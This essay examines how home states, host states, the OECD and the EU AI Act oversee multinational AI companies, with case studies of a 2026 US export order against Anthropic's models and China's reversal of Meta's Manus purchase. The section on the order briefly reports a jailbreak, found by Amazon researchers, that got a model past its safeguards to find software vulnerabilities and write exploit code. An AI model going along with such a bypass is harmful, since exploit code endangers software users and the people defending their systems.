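# National and international oversight of multinational AI companies

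## States, AI companies and the reach of national law

Overseeing multinational AI companies means finding out what they do, setting rules for them and making sure they follow those rules. National governments do most of this work, but their laws mostly apply only within their own borders. A few companies, most of them American, build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), and people in nearly every country use those models. If a model built in San Francisco causes harm in Lyon or Nairobi, it is not obvious who can hold the company to account.

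Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a convenient example because it has had to disclose a good deal about itself in filing to sell shares to the public. Nearly 80% of consumer use of Claude came from outside the United States, by the company's own count (Reuters, *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US*, 2025). The company has subsidiaries and operations in the UK, the EU, Canada and the Asia-Pacific region (IANS, *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue*). It trains its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced chips. Amazon and Google also invest heavily in Anthropic, supply it with computing power and compete with it.

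The United States accounts for a larger share of Anthropic's revenue than of its users. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), which draws on a copy of the confidential filing, reports that the country accounted for nearly two-thirds of the company's 2025 sales. The two shares measure different things, since most of the revenue comes from customers who pay by volume and many people who chat with Claude pay nothing. But a country can have a great many users and still bring in only a small part of the company's income, so a threat to close its market may not worry the company much.

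An American AI company's headquarters, senior staff and most of its assets are in the United States. So are the people who control the model weights, the trained parameters that in effect are the model. The company can copy the weights to a data centre abroad because they are files, but staff at headquarters decide whether to do so.

A company's home state is the state where it has its headquarters and most of its staff and assets. A host state is any other state where people use the company's systems. The United States is the home state of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and nearly every other country is a host state to them. France is the home state of the developer Mistral and a host state to the American companies.

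### What a state may claim and what it can enforce

International law recognises several grounds on which a state may apply its law to a company. The simplest is territory, which covers conduct inside the state's borders. Nationality allows a state to bind its own citizens and companies wherever they act. Many states also claim authority over conduct abroad that has substantial effects at home, and this ground has caused most of the disputes.

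States usually regulate conduct within their territory first and extend their laws abroad only when companies evade them. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, in *AI regulation*, describe this as a game in three steps. First, a government regulates local conduct. Companies then comply, leave the market, or move the regulated activity somewhere more lenient while still serving the same customers. Finally, the government either tolerates the evasion or adopts an extraterritorial rule, which applies to conduct or companies outside its territory. Antitrust law followed this pattern. American and European authorities at first pursued only violations on their own soil. As international cartels grew, they moved to an effects-based approach, which lets them pursue a price-fixing deal that raises domestic prices, wherever the conspirators met. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 also extended national law abroad,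 but on the basis of where a company is based rather than domestic effects. After an appeals court ruled that Microsoft need not give the FBI emails stored in European data centres, Congress required US-based companies to hand over data under a warrant or subpoena wherever it is stored.

When Google built Google Books, it made sure to scan the books in the United States, where the doctrine of fair use protected the scanning. European readers could use the service, but the copying that might have broken European copyright law had not happened in Europe. An AI company can similarly train a model in one country and offer it in another. If the second country's law covers only local conduct, it does not apply to the training.

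In May 2023 Canada's federal privacy commissioner and three provincial counterparts opened an investigation into how OpenAI had collected personal information to train the models behind ChatGPT. They concluded that Canada's federal privacy act applied to the company, according to Mondaq's *Canadian Privacy Regulators Publish Findings And Guidance On OpenAI Privacy Compliance*. Canadian law requires a real and substantial connection to the country, which a company can have without an office or server there.

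A state can make rules for a foreign company more easily than it can enforce them. The classic authority is the *Lotus* case of 1927, which arose from a collision on the high seas between a French steamer and a Turkish one. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, allowed Turkey to try the French officer of the watch even though the collision happened outside Turkish territory. It also held that no state may exercise its power on another state's soil without permission. Turkey was able to try the officer because he had come ashore in Constantinople. If he had sailed straight home to France, the Turkish law would have been just as valid, but Turkey could have done little to enforce it.

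A host state can write a rule for OpenAI, but without help from the United States, its inspectors cannot enter the company's San Francisco office and its courts cannot seize a bank account there. Lancieri et al. point out that large physical assets expose a company to the police powers of the state where they are located, while a digital service can be supplied from abroad, as online gambling is in countries that ban it. Frontier AI combines the two, because companies can supply the service remotely but depend on data centres, which are among the largest physical assets in the economy. A state with a data centre on its territory therefore has some leverage over the company, while a state with only users has to rely on market access, which is permission to sell or offer a service in its territory.

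Often the company complies, out of prudence or because the change costs it little. On 6 May 2026, Canadian regulators published findings that OpenAI had breached privacy law in several ways, and issued recommendations. Engadget's *Canadian officials claim OpenAI violated federal and provincial privacy laws* reports that OpenAI had by then retired the offending models and begun filtering personal information out of its training data, and that it agreed to make further changes within three to six months. Canada did get a foreign company to change its practices, but the process took three years, and the findings concerned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, models from a much earlier stage of the technology.

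Few governments routinely apply their laws abroad. One reason, according to Lancieri and colleagues, is that if many countries apply their rules to the same product, the company faces overlapping and sometimes contradictory duties that it cannot escape by moving. They doubt that either the United States or the European Union will impose its AI rules on everyone else, and they expect fragmentation with occasional periods of cooperation.

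### The five functions of oversight

Oversight involves five separate functions, and an authority may have one without the others. Saying that a government "regulates" a company may therefore leave unclear what the government can do.

- Finding out means learning what the company does, whether or not a rule covers it. Canada's regulators did this when they looked into OpenAI's training data.
- Setting rules means deciding what the company must or must not do, as the European Union did in its AI Act.
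- Checking compliance means comparing conduct with the rule. Inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency do this when they account for a country's nuclear material.
- Compelling change means making the company act differently from now on, as a US order did when it cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models.
- Punishing a breach means imposing a cost for what the company has already done. Under the AI Act, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) sets out.

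Compelling a company to act and punishing it often achieve different things. A dangerous model can keep running for two years before a fine is imposed, while an order to switch it off does not help the people it has already harmed. Finding out what a company is doing is also different from checking its compliance. A regulator can only check compliance with rules that exist, and with a new technology the most important facts may be ones that nobody has thought to write a rule about.

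### The older debate about multinationals

Governments worried about this long before AI. In 1971 the Harvard economist Raymond Vernon published *Sovereignty at Bay*, a book about the American companies that had spread around the world since the Second World War. He began by remarking that sovereign states were suddenly feeling naked. Another economist, Charles Kindleberger, had gone further in 1969 and declared the nation-state "just about through as an economic unit." The alarm did not last, and by the late 1970s C. Fred Bergsten, a senior US Treasury official, could observe that most governments had proved able to deal with these firms.

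Twenty years after *Sovereignty at Bay*, Vernon (1993) reused the title for an essay in which he regretted choosing it and advised young authors to avoid a title that carries "only half the message". The missing half seems to be that states and multinationals need each other. Eden, a scholar of international business, quotes a passage from the essay that describes them as two systems, each with popular consent behind it and each potentially useful to the other, but with features that set them at odds. Kobrin (2009) reviewed the literature and argued that its mainstream had never predicted the end of the nation-state, and that multinationals remain "firmly rooted in national territorial jurisdiction." On this reading, a multinational is a group of national companies under common control. Each company is subject to some government's authority, but no government has authority over the whole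 group.

In the 1970s, governments at the United Nations began work on a Code of Conduct on Transnational Corporations, which IHRB's *Looking Back, Looking Ahead* (2016) describes as the first international attempt at comprehensive rules for relations between governments and such companies. In the draft published by the United Nations (1983), even the definition of a transnational corporation was still in square brackets, which mark text not yet agreed. According to the United Nations (1991), the General Assembly judged that a newer text needed more discussion before governments could accept it by consensus. The talks ended in 1993 with no code adopted.

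Accounts differ on who was to blame. Collins (1990), in *Codifying Corporate Accountability*, named the United States as the main obstacle. Inter Press Service's *EU Aims to Scuttle Treaty on Human Rights Abuses* (2014) blamed business and its Western allies, and found a similar alliance opposing a new treaty effort at the UN Human Rights Council. The retrospective *United Nations Code of Conduct on Transnational Corporations* points to host governments, which by the early 1990s were loosening their rules to attract foreign investment. These explanations are broadly compatible, since the home states of the big companies had never wanted a strict code, and the host states lost much of their reason to insist on one when they began competing for the companies' investment.

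### The OECD Guidelines and their complaint system

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich market economies, adopted a less ambitious text, the Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, in June 1976. The Guidelines are recommendations from governments to companies on subjects such as human rights, disclosure and consumer interests, and companies have no legal duty to follow them. Each of these governments, however, must run a National Contact Point, an office that promotes the Guidelines and, since 2000, also hears complaints. There are 52 of these offices, according to the OECD's *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct* (2026).

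Anyone from any country can complain about a company that operates "in or from" the territory of a contact point, so the system covers both home and host states. The office first decides whether the complaint deserves a closer look. If so, it offers mediation and later publishes a statement, often with recommendations and sometimes with a finding that the company has not observed the Guidelines. In April 2021, a drivers' alliance complained about Uber to the Dutch contact point, but the two sides could not agree on terms for mediation. In May 2025, the office found that Uber had fallen short of the Guidelines in three ways, including by using an algorithm to deactivate drivers. It then made recommendations, which were the only measure available to it.

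Of the five functions, the contact points do some finding out and some checking, but they do not compel or punish. Companies know this, and the most common reason that cases ended without agreement in 2025 (39%) was that the company declined to take part in mediation. The average concluded case took about 29 months, against a target of 12 to 14. Contact points reported following up on their recommendations in six cases, and could say in only two that the company had carried out all of them.

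The Guidelines apply to AI, and since February 2026 there has been a manual for applying them, the *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. The OECD describes it as a tool for putting its voluntary standards into practice. It sets out six steps for companies, from writing responsible conduct into their policies to helping repair harm they have caused. It addresses suppliers of data, chips, computing power and capital as well as developers and businesses that use AI, a wider range than most AI laws cover. In *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, OECD Watch, a network of civil-society groups that monitors the Guidelines, found the document useful but was disappointed by how few of AI's human and environmental risks it identifies.

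No complaint against a frontier AI company has become well known. Contact points received a record 120 complaints in 2025, and 13 of them concerned information and communication, the sector in which the OECD includes AI companies. The OECD's annual report mentions no AI case, but it describes only a handful of complaints by name, so there may be one. If someone filed a complaint against OpenAI or Anthropic, the American contact point would probably take the lead, since the headquarters country handled two-thirds of the cases closed in 2025 in which the harm arose in one member country and the company had its headquarters in another.

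Groups that want an AI company punished still turn to national authorities with the power to do it. The privacy group noyb accuses Scale AI, a supplier of training data, of illegally monitoring its freelancers. It wanted the company fined and filed complaints with the data-protection regulators of four European countries. Reuters' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers* reports that Scale calls the claims unfounded. Two environmental groups, ClientEarth and Leitmotiv, accused OpenAI before the UN Human Rights Council over pollution from its data centres. StartupCafe's *OpenAI (ChatGPT), acuzată la ONU de încălcarea drepturilor omului* reports that their complaint has no direct legal effect.

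### Bremmer's claim, and the reply

Ian Bremmer, a political scientist and head of the consultancy Eurasia Group, has made a bolder claim than Vernon's. In his 2021 *Foreign Affairs* essay *The Technopolar Moment*, he argued that the largest technology companies exercise a form of sovereignty over digital space, because they decide what happens there and governments largely cannot. He pointed out that in the days after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Facebook and Twitter, not a court or legislature, shut off the president's accounts. In 2023, he and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, extended the argument to AI in *The AI Power Paradox* and concluded that governments would have to involve the companies in making the rules.

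AI companies set terms for their users, watch for violations and close accounts, which is much of what governments would like to do to the companies. They also sometimes have information that the state lacks. In 2025, months before the February 2026 attack at Tumbler Ridge, Canada, OpenAI reportedly flagged the alleged shooter's account for warnings of real-world violence but did not tell the police at the time.

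The reply to Bremmer is that companies' power depends on conditions that states supply. Canada's response to the shooting supports this. Regulators demanded a change, and OpenAI agreed to work more closely with the country's police and health agencies. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that US export controls on chips could limit where it builds data centres, that visa decisions could lose it staff, and that tension between China and Taiwan threatens its supply of chips. By early 2026 the company had signed up for 3.5 gigawatts of computing capacity, which has to be connected to a power grid. Its claim to own its models and its contracts with customers have value because courts enforce them. Unlike a sovereign, it also has to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares.

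AI companies depend on states, so "sovereignty" is too strong a word for what they have. But this is a weaker objection to Bremmer's claim than it may seem, because the companies do not depend on all states equally. They depend heavily on the United States and, for chips, on Taiwan. The European Union gives them a large market, but they depend rather little on most other countries. Bremmer's claim looks exaggerated from Washington, but it may seem fair to a small host state that has no data centre or chip factory and provides a fraction of a percent of a company's revenue.

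## Control by the home state: the US order on Anthropic's models

On a Friday afternoon in June 2026, the US government sent Anthropic a letter, and by that night the company's two newest models were unavailable worldwide. The United States could act far faster than Canada had with OpenAI because it is Anthropic's home state.

The Trump administration and Anthropic had been in conflict since the winter. In February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for "any lawful purpose" and asked for exceptions covering autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some observers saw the June order as further punishment, while others thought Anthropic had brought it on itself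 by advertising how dangerous its model was.

### The launch and the order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) describes Fable 5 as the first wide release from a significantly more powerful class of model. Fable 5 came with classifiers, small AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. The US government tested Fable 5 before the launch. According to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a person close to the company said that officials had approved the release.

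On 12 June, at 5:21 pm Eastern time, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign national access to it. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was switching both models off for every customer, including Americans. Its other models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed online.

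Lutnick's stated reason was an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. He did not explain how that might happen. Officials told Anthropic verbally that they had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting past Fable 5's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found it. They prompted Fable 5 in a way that got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

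Anthropic did not think this justified a recall. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tried could produce the same exploit. If that is right, the order denied foreigners something they could easily get elsewhere. But these are a company's tests of its own product, and the government does not seem to have published an evaluation to compare them with.

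### Eighteen days of talks

Anthropic's technical staff met officials nearly every day. On 14 June more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. On 18 June four members of Congress sent Lutnick twelve questions, including what evidence he had, what criteria would lead him to withdraw the order and who would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). On 23 June a customer, the litigation-technology company Legion, sued the government in Washington (The Star, *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model*, 2026).

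On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter exempting "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Fable 5 remained unavailable, so government-approved organisations regained access to the version with fewer safeguards before the general public could use the safer one.

The White House had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of government-approved partners. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI agreed but said it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default. OpenAI had received a request rather than an order, but it had just seen the government issue an order on Anthropic's models.

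The Commerce Department withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on the release of future ones and report malicious activity, according to Mint's *‘We'll begin restoring access tomorrow’*. It also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also interrupts more harmless coding work. The department kept the right to reimpose the requirement if Anthropic breaks its commitments, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*.

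### Whether access to a model is an export

Export controls traditionally cover things that leave the country, such as machine parts, blueprints or software. They also cover "deemed exports". If a company in Texas shows controlled technology to an Iranian engineer in its own office, this legally counts as an export to Iran. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs these controls, can send a company a confidential "is informed" letter notifying it that it needs a licence for a particular transaction, and Lutnick used such a letter.

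He relied on two provisions. One allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with military intelligence in certain countries. The other, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Neither provision establishes that someone who types a question into Fable 5 and reads the answer has received an export.

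Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is a considerable stretch. A deemed export requires someone to "release" technology or source code to a foreigner, and a user of Fable 5 never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release of it. It had also issued three advisory opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, saying that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that all three were still on the bureau's website in June. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that at least some legislators thought it lacked that power.

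The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which someone sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories of doing this. If enough access lets someone copy much of what a model can do, access begins to look like a transfer of the technology. But the same argument could apply to ordinary software. An engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from the version of a program that a computer runs, but the rules expressly exclude that version from deemed exports.

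Even if access is an export, the order was much broader than the reason for it. The military-intelligence provision covers a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but Lutnick's order also applied to Canadians and Danes. Mayer Brown accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but call a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

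A court might well have agreed with the critics, but none ruled on the question because Legion dropped its suit once access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* confirms. The legal theory could therefore still be used in another letter.

### Why Anthropic complied at once

Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply, according to NewsTimes (2026), which reprinted a Bloomberg report on the letter. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so in practice the order affected all users. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, such as a French tourist in Boston. Many customers had also built the models into their own products, and Greenberg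 Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that a foreign contractor might be using a controlled model indirectly, through a coding tool or an automated workflow.

The company could have both complied and sued. It had done this over the Pentagon's supply-chain label and won. NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* reports that a federal judge ruled in late August that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing Anthropic for its criticism. But that ruling came almost six months after the designation, and the government was expected to fight it. Negotiation brought Fable 5 back in under three weeks. Anthropic was also preparing its share sale, and an open fight with the government over whether it could sell its best product would have been a poor start to the sale. A legally weak order can still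 be effective if the company loses more by waiting for a judge than by giving way.

### What happened to Mythos 5

Fortune (2026) described the lifting of controls as a return to the situation of two weeks earlier, which is accurate for Fable 5 but overstated for Mythos 5, at least for foreign partners.

The 26 June letter had let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. When the department dropped the licence requirement four days later, Anthropic no longer needed permission to offer the model to anyone else. Yet the company wrote in its 30 June announcement that it was still coordinating with the government to widen access to the other domestic and international partners in Glasswing. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), published on 21 August, announced that the model was available through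 Claude Security and promised to bring it to partners' cyber defence tools. It is less clear when, or whether, each foreign partner got the model back.

Anthropic said in September that the successor, Mythos 5.1, went only to "a set of U.S. organizations." No public order required this restriction. The government still seems to have a say over who gets the most capable hacking model, even though the order that first gave it that say is no longer in force.

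### Reactions abroad and the "trusted partners" scheme

The order came days before the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, met in Évian, France. According to The Indian Express, it reminded many officials in Europe and the UK how much they depend on American models, and in India it revived a debate over whether the country should build its own models or rely on open-source ones. French President Emmanuel Macron told the US government that making Mythos more widely available was in America's interest, because nobody would pay for American AI if they feared that someone could shut it off at any moment.

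This is a good argument, but the threat it describes would develop slowly. A hospital or bank that loses a model can switch to another, but the next best models in June were mostly American too. The threat becomes serious only if foreigners can build or buy something comparable outside the United States, which takes years.

G7 leaders discussed a remedy that would have given a limited number of "trusted partners" access to American frontier models, according to Rose, Rinke and Payne (2026) in *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models*. Macron expected progress within weeks. On 26 June, Lutnick used the same phrase in his second letter, but the partners Anthropic announced that day were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. By December 2026, no G7 government appears to have announced a working scheme for foreign partners.

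Events that autumn suggest that even a close ally's access was not secure. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until US agencies had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes a senior official as explaining, "Because they're American companies." Anthropic did not give AISI Mythos 5.1. AISI's director told a parliamentary committee that the institute still had early access to other leading models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. A British official confirmed the American request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, while the UK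 government played down its importance.

In October the administration again allowed developers to give the institute early access, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026), which relays a report that neither the White House nor the companies had confirmed. If the report is right, Britain has regained its access but, as before, only for as long as Washington does not object.

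### The voluntary instruments

The June order was odd because the administration's declared policy was voluntary cooperation. Ten days earlier, on 2 June, Trump had signed an executive order that told agencies to set up a voluntary framework. Developers could give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release and agree with officials on who the early users would be.

In July a member of a congressional committee asked Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, how the government could make the next company come forward if the framework was voluntary (S&P Global, 2026). Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", which implies that a company that declines to volunteer may get a letter imposing such limits. The public could not easily see what the companies were volunteering for. On 9 September, advocacy groups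 were still asking the White House to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a further document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee compliance. NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding".

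It had no public timetable until 3 December, when members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories. (The White House listed SpaceX this time where the September reports had named xAI.) CNA gives the dates that came out of the meeting:

| Date | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety; announce a process for controls that keep models from entering digital systems in unexpected ways |
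| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place; "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

In early December all of these dates were still in the future, and the White House, which reported the promises and deadlines, gave no evidence that any company had yet met one. Even after the dates pass, it may be hard to tell how much has changed, because each company hires its own auditor, writes its own standards and asks its own board whether it has kept them. A public company also pays its financial auditor, but that auditor works to accounting standards the company did not write and can lose its licence for a bad audit. The accord's published milestones include neither independently written standards nor a comparable penalty for auditors.

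### Manus and the attempt to leave

If a home state has this much power, a company might try to move. The clearest test so far is Manus, an AI agent for tasks such as research and coding, whose home state was China.

Butterfly Effect, the start-up behind Manus, was founded in China in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In May 2025 the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in it. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) describes how the company then closed its Chinese offices, laid off employees, moved to Singapore and re-incorporated there, which let it avoid US limits on investment in Chinese AI firms. In December Meta bought it for more than $2 billion. By then its headquarters and core team were in Singapore, so by the usual definition Singapore had become its home state.

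Chinese regulators did not accept this and began reviewing the deal in January 2026. In March they barred two of the co-founders from leaving the country. In April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's top economic planning agency, prohibited the foreign investment and told the parties to cancel the purchase, which they had already completed. The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* reports that one person briefed on the decision thought it was mostly a warning to others and a bargaining chip, since a finished deal is hard to undo.

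Meta undid the deal anyway. *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026) reports that Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus by 12 June, the day of the Anthropic order. On 11 August Manus announced its return to independence. It said it would delete data that certain users had generated since 29 December, the day Meta acquired it, and gave them until 23 August to make copies (*Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal*, 2026). In a statement, Manus attributed this to "regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world" (*Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026).

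So moving the headquarters did not free Manus from China's influence. China could still reach the founders in person, which probably gave it more influence than any claim over a Singaporean corporation. It stopped an American company from owning Manus but did not get the start-up back, and Manus kept operating from Singapore. A former home state seems able to block a company's sale but not to run its business.

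An American frontier company would find it harder to leave than Manus did, which had to move a team and a product. Anthropic would have to take its model weights, and sending those abroad is much closer to an ordinary export than letting a foreigner chat with the model. It would also need somewhere to run them, with chips whose export the United States controls.

### How much of oversight the home state performs

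The United States is strongest at compelling change. It got two Anthropic models switched off worldwide within hours and obtained lasting commitments in exchange for allowing them back on. But it can do this only to companies within its reach. Kimi K2.7, which Anthropic says found the same vulnerabilities, stayed available throughout.

The government is also unusually well placed to examine Anthropic's models. It had early access to Fable 5, and Anthropic has since promised government testers more access, computing power and staff to work with them. Yet pre-release testing did not stop the launch, and the government acted after it learned of the report from Amazon's researchers. Kessler told the committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested both the old and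 the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

The American record is weakest on rules. Before 12 June, nobody outside the government knew what level of jailbreak would trigger a recall, and no standard has been published since. Kessler confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the letter and said that no such review was required. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that private letters to individual companies were increasingly replacing rules that apply equally to all of them. Anthropic itself had said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute. Lutnick threatened penalties but never needed to impose them. Customers who had done nothing wrong bore much of the burden of the shutdown.

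Americans had some ways to challenge their government. Their representatives questioned Lutnick and Kessler, a customer sued, and a judge ruled for Anthropic in the separate Pentagon case. People in other countries, who make up most of Claude's consumer users, lost access the same evening and could not vote out anyone involved in the decision. Macron, who leads one of the richest of those countries, could only tell Washington that the decision was bad for business.

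## Control through a large market: the European Union's AI Act

The AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, sets conditions for offering AI in the European Union, a market of about 450 million people, most of them well off by world standards. Apart from Mistral, nearly all the companies that build frontier AI are foreign to the EU, which makes it in effect a very large host state. Because it is not Anthropic's home state, it could not have switched off the company's models worldwide, as the United States did in June.

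### How the Act binds a company in San Francisco

The Act regulates the supply of a model, so it matters little where the company trained it. Article 2, reproduced in the ETO AGORA database of AI laws, covers any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. This includes free models offered in the course of business. The drafters also tried to prevent companies from doing what Google had done with Google Books. Under one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages that guide interpretation, a provider should have a policy for respecting EU copyright law wherever the training took place.

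A provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before it offers a model there, under the article reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. The representative verifies that the technical documentation exists and keeps a copy for the authorities for ten years, according to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.54*. If the representative has reason to think that the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and explain why to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission (the EU's executive) that supervises these models. The EU therefore has a contact and a set of documents within reach of European courts, though the model's weights can stay in America.

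Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning the potential for large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold. A fixed threshold becomes outdated as training methods change.

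Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to test it, including by simulated attack; assess and reduce the risks; report serious incidents; and protect the weights and hardware. These duties still apply if the provider publishes the weights, as Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes. But the provider does not need a licence before release, and it carries out most of the tests itself.

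### The code of practice

The duties are broad, so independent experts wrote a voluntary code of practice on how to meet them. The code was published in July 2025 and has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Commission lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral as signatories, and *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) also lists Amazon. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

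Meta refused to sign the code. Months before the final text appeared, its chief lobbyist, Joel Kaplan, had complained that the code would impose unworkable and technically unfeasible requirements, according to Portfolio's *Indul a nagy brüsszeli AI-hadjárat* (2025). Meta must still comply with the Act. Under *Article 55, EU AI Act*, providers of systemic-risk models who do not sign the code must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means. The Commission has also warned non-signatories to expect more requests for information.

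### From a letter to a recall

Christoph explains that the Commission's powers over these providers increase in stages. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so if those documents and information are insufficient, or if the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts, warns of a systemic risk. It can request access to the model through the interface that programmers use or by other technical means, including source code.

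Under Article 93, the Commission can require the provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk or, at the extreme, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may first hold a "structured dialogue" and make any commitments the provider offers there legally binding, much as it does in competition cases.

A withdrawal would work well against a model that runs on the company's own servers, since the company can stop serving European customers. It would work badly against an open-weight model, because people who have already downloaded the weights would keep them.

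### What a fine could cost

Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that has broken the rules intentionally or negligently. The ceiling is 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the sum is:

0.03 × €50 billion = €1.5 billion

The €15 million figure is the cap only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. The calculation uses the turnover of the whole group, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #11* points out, so a company cannot reduce the fine by selling through a small European subsidiary. Christoph estimates that the cap for Alphabet, Google's parent, would exceed €9 billion. He gives a lower cap of 1% for refusing to provide information or access to a model, but the text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for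 providers of general-purpose AI models* applies the same 3% cap to these refusals.

Whether a company would leave Europe to avoid such a fine depends partly on how much profit it makes there. Suppose that the €50 billion company earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU, or €10 billion a year, and keeps 20% of that as profit. Leaving would cost it €2 billion a year, while the fine would be at most €1.5 billion, or nine months of European profit. More generally, the maximum fine equals 0.03 / (*s* × *m*) years of European profit, where *s* is Europe's share of the company's revenue and *m* is the profit margin there. If Europe's share in this example were only 5%, the maximum fine would equal three years of European profit, and a threat to leave would be easier to believe.

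Europe's actual share of sales is not public for most of these companies. Nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's 2025 sales were American, so Europe's share must be below about a third and is probably well below it. A company that loses money today may also want Europe for its future growth, so this year's profit understates what it would lose by leaving. The cost of staying includes compliance, repeated fines and possibly changes to the product.

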